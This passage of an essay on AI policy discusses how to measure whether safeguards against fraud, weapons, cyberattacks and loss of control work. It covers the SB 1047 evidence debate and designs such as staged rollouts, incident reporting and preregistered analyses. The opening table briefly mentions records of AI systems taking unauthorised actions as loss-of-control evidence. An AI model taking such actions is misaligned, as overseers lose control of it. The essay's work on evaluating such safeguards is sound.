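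| Loss of control | Staged tests, records of unauthorised actions, expert judgement | Developers can count small failures, but nobody knows how often these would lead to a catastrophe |

A company can estimate how much money a safeguard against fraud saves. For mass-casualty weapons and loss of control, it can measure only whether a safeguard blocks particular requests or actions, and has to rely on judgement to estimate how much harm that prevents. Success against fraud is poor evidence that safeguards against the other harms work, because a company can train a fraud filter on thousands of confirmed thefts every month but has no confirmed attacks on which to train a filter for biological weapons.

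Cyberattacks fall in between. Minor attacks are common enough to appear in insurers' records, so a large effect on them might be visible, but an attack that shuts down a power grid is as hard to count as the harms in the last two rows.

### How much evidence should a law need?

During the 2024 debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", because a major law could otherwise do more harm than good. They recommended research on marginal risk, more transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and a plan that matches possible developments to suitable responses.

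Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and opposed SB 1047. It read their calls as implying that governments should ignore such risks until they learned more.

Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of proof favours risks that are easy to measure or have already caused harm. They compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They also criticise the statement for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI companies. A note later added to the statement says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

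Casper and colleagues' most useful point is that there are two kinds of rule. A *substantive* rule, such as a ban on releasing a certain model, limits what developers can do with their systems. A *process* rule, such as a duty to assess risks or report incidents, governs how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules.

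The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since both want more transparency. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a register of capable models might help, but they want more research on which models the rules should cover and what developers should disclose. Casper and colleagues would impose reporting duties now. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about whether better evidence will arrive without new rules.

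In an invented example, a law costs $50 million a year and has a 30% chance of averting $300 million of harm a year and a 70% chance of averting none. The table gives the expected net benefit over ten years, without discounting.

| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pass the law now and never learn whether it works | $400 million |
| Pass it now, learn after two years and repeal it if it fails | $680 million |
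| Wait two years, learn from other research and pass it only if it would work | $600 million |
| Wait two years, learn nothing and pass it anyway | $320 million |

Waiting is better than passing a law that nobody can evaluate if research can provide the answer in the meantime, but it wastes two years if the evidence can come only from having the law. The best policy is to act now and find out whether the law works, because that avoids keeping a useless law for eight more years.

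The high standard that Bommasani and colleagues propose applies to evidence of a *risk*. Even overwhelming evidence that AI helps hackers would not show that a particular law stops them. Process rules don't automatically provide evidence that a law works. If every developer starts reporting on the same day that it adds a safeguard, the reports contain no data from before the safeguard for comparison. Casper and colleagues say that process rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones, which is plausible but needs checking.

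Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes a middle course in which public bodies act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainty, monitor the results and revise the rules. This is sensible, but officials can revise a rule well only if they can tell from the results whether it worked.

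### Rules designed for measurement

Phased start dates can provide the comparison group that a worldwide launch removes. A regulator that plans to inspect the AI systems of 200 hospitals could choose at random which 100 to inspect first, then compare errors at those hospitals with errors at the 100 still waiting. There are too few leading AI developers to divide in this way, but each could introduce a new safeguard through a randomised staged rollout if a short delay is acceptable. Researchers would still have to check whether harm had moved to other companies.

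Mandatory incident reporting should begin well before the safeguards it will help to evaluate. Suppose developers voluntarily report 30 incidents in 2026. A reporting duty raises the number to 90 in 2027, and compulsory safeguards reduce it to 60 in 2028. The fall from 90 to 60 suggests that the safeguards averted about 30 incidents, if reporting stayed equally thorough and nothing else changed. If the reporting duty and the safeguards had both started in 2027, and the safeguards had worked as well that year, reported incidents would have doubled from 30 to 60 and the safeguards would have looked harmful.

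If developers added the safeguards in anticipation, during 2027, the reported fall in incidents would be too small. Regulators could reduce this error by asking companies to preserve records from before the announcement, so that researchers could later count incidents the same way in both periods.

Researchers should also register their analysis plan before they see any results. The plan would state the outcome they will measure, the comparison group, how the company detects harm, and how small an effect would count as failure. This would prevent companies and critics from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want. The company should promise in the same plan to disclose any other safeguards it changes during the study.

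The registered outcome could be money lost for payment fraud, but for biological weapons it would have to measure an earlier step, such as the share of trial participants who complete a harmless substitute task with and without the safeguard. The plan should include skilled participants as well as novices.
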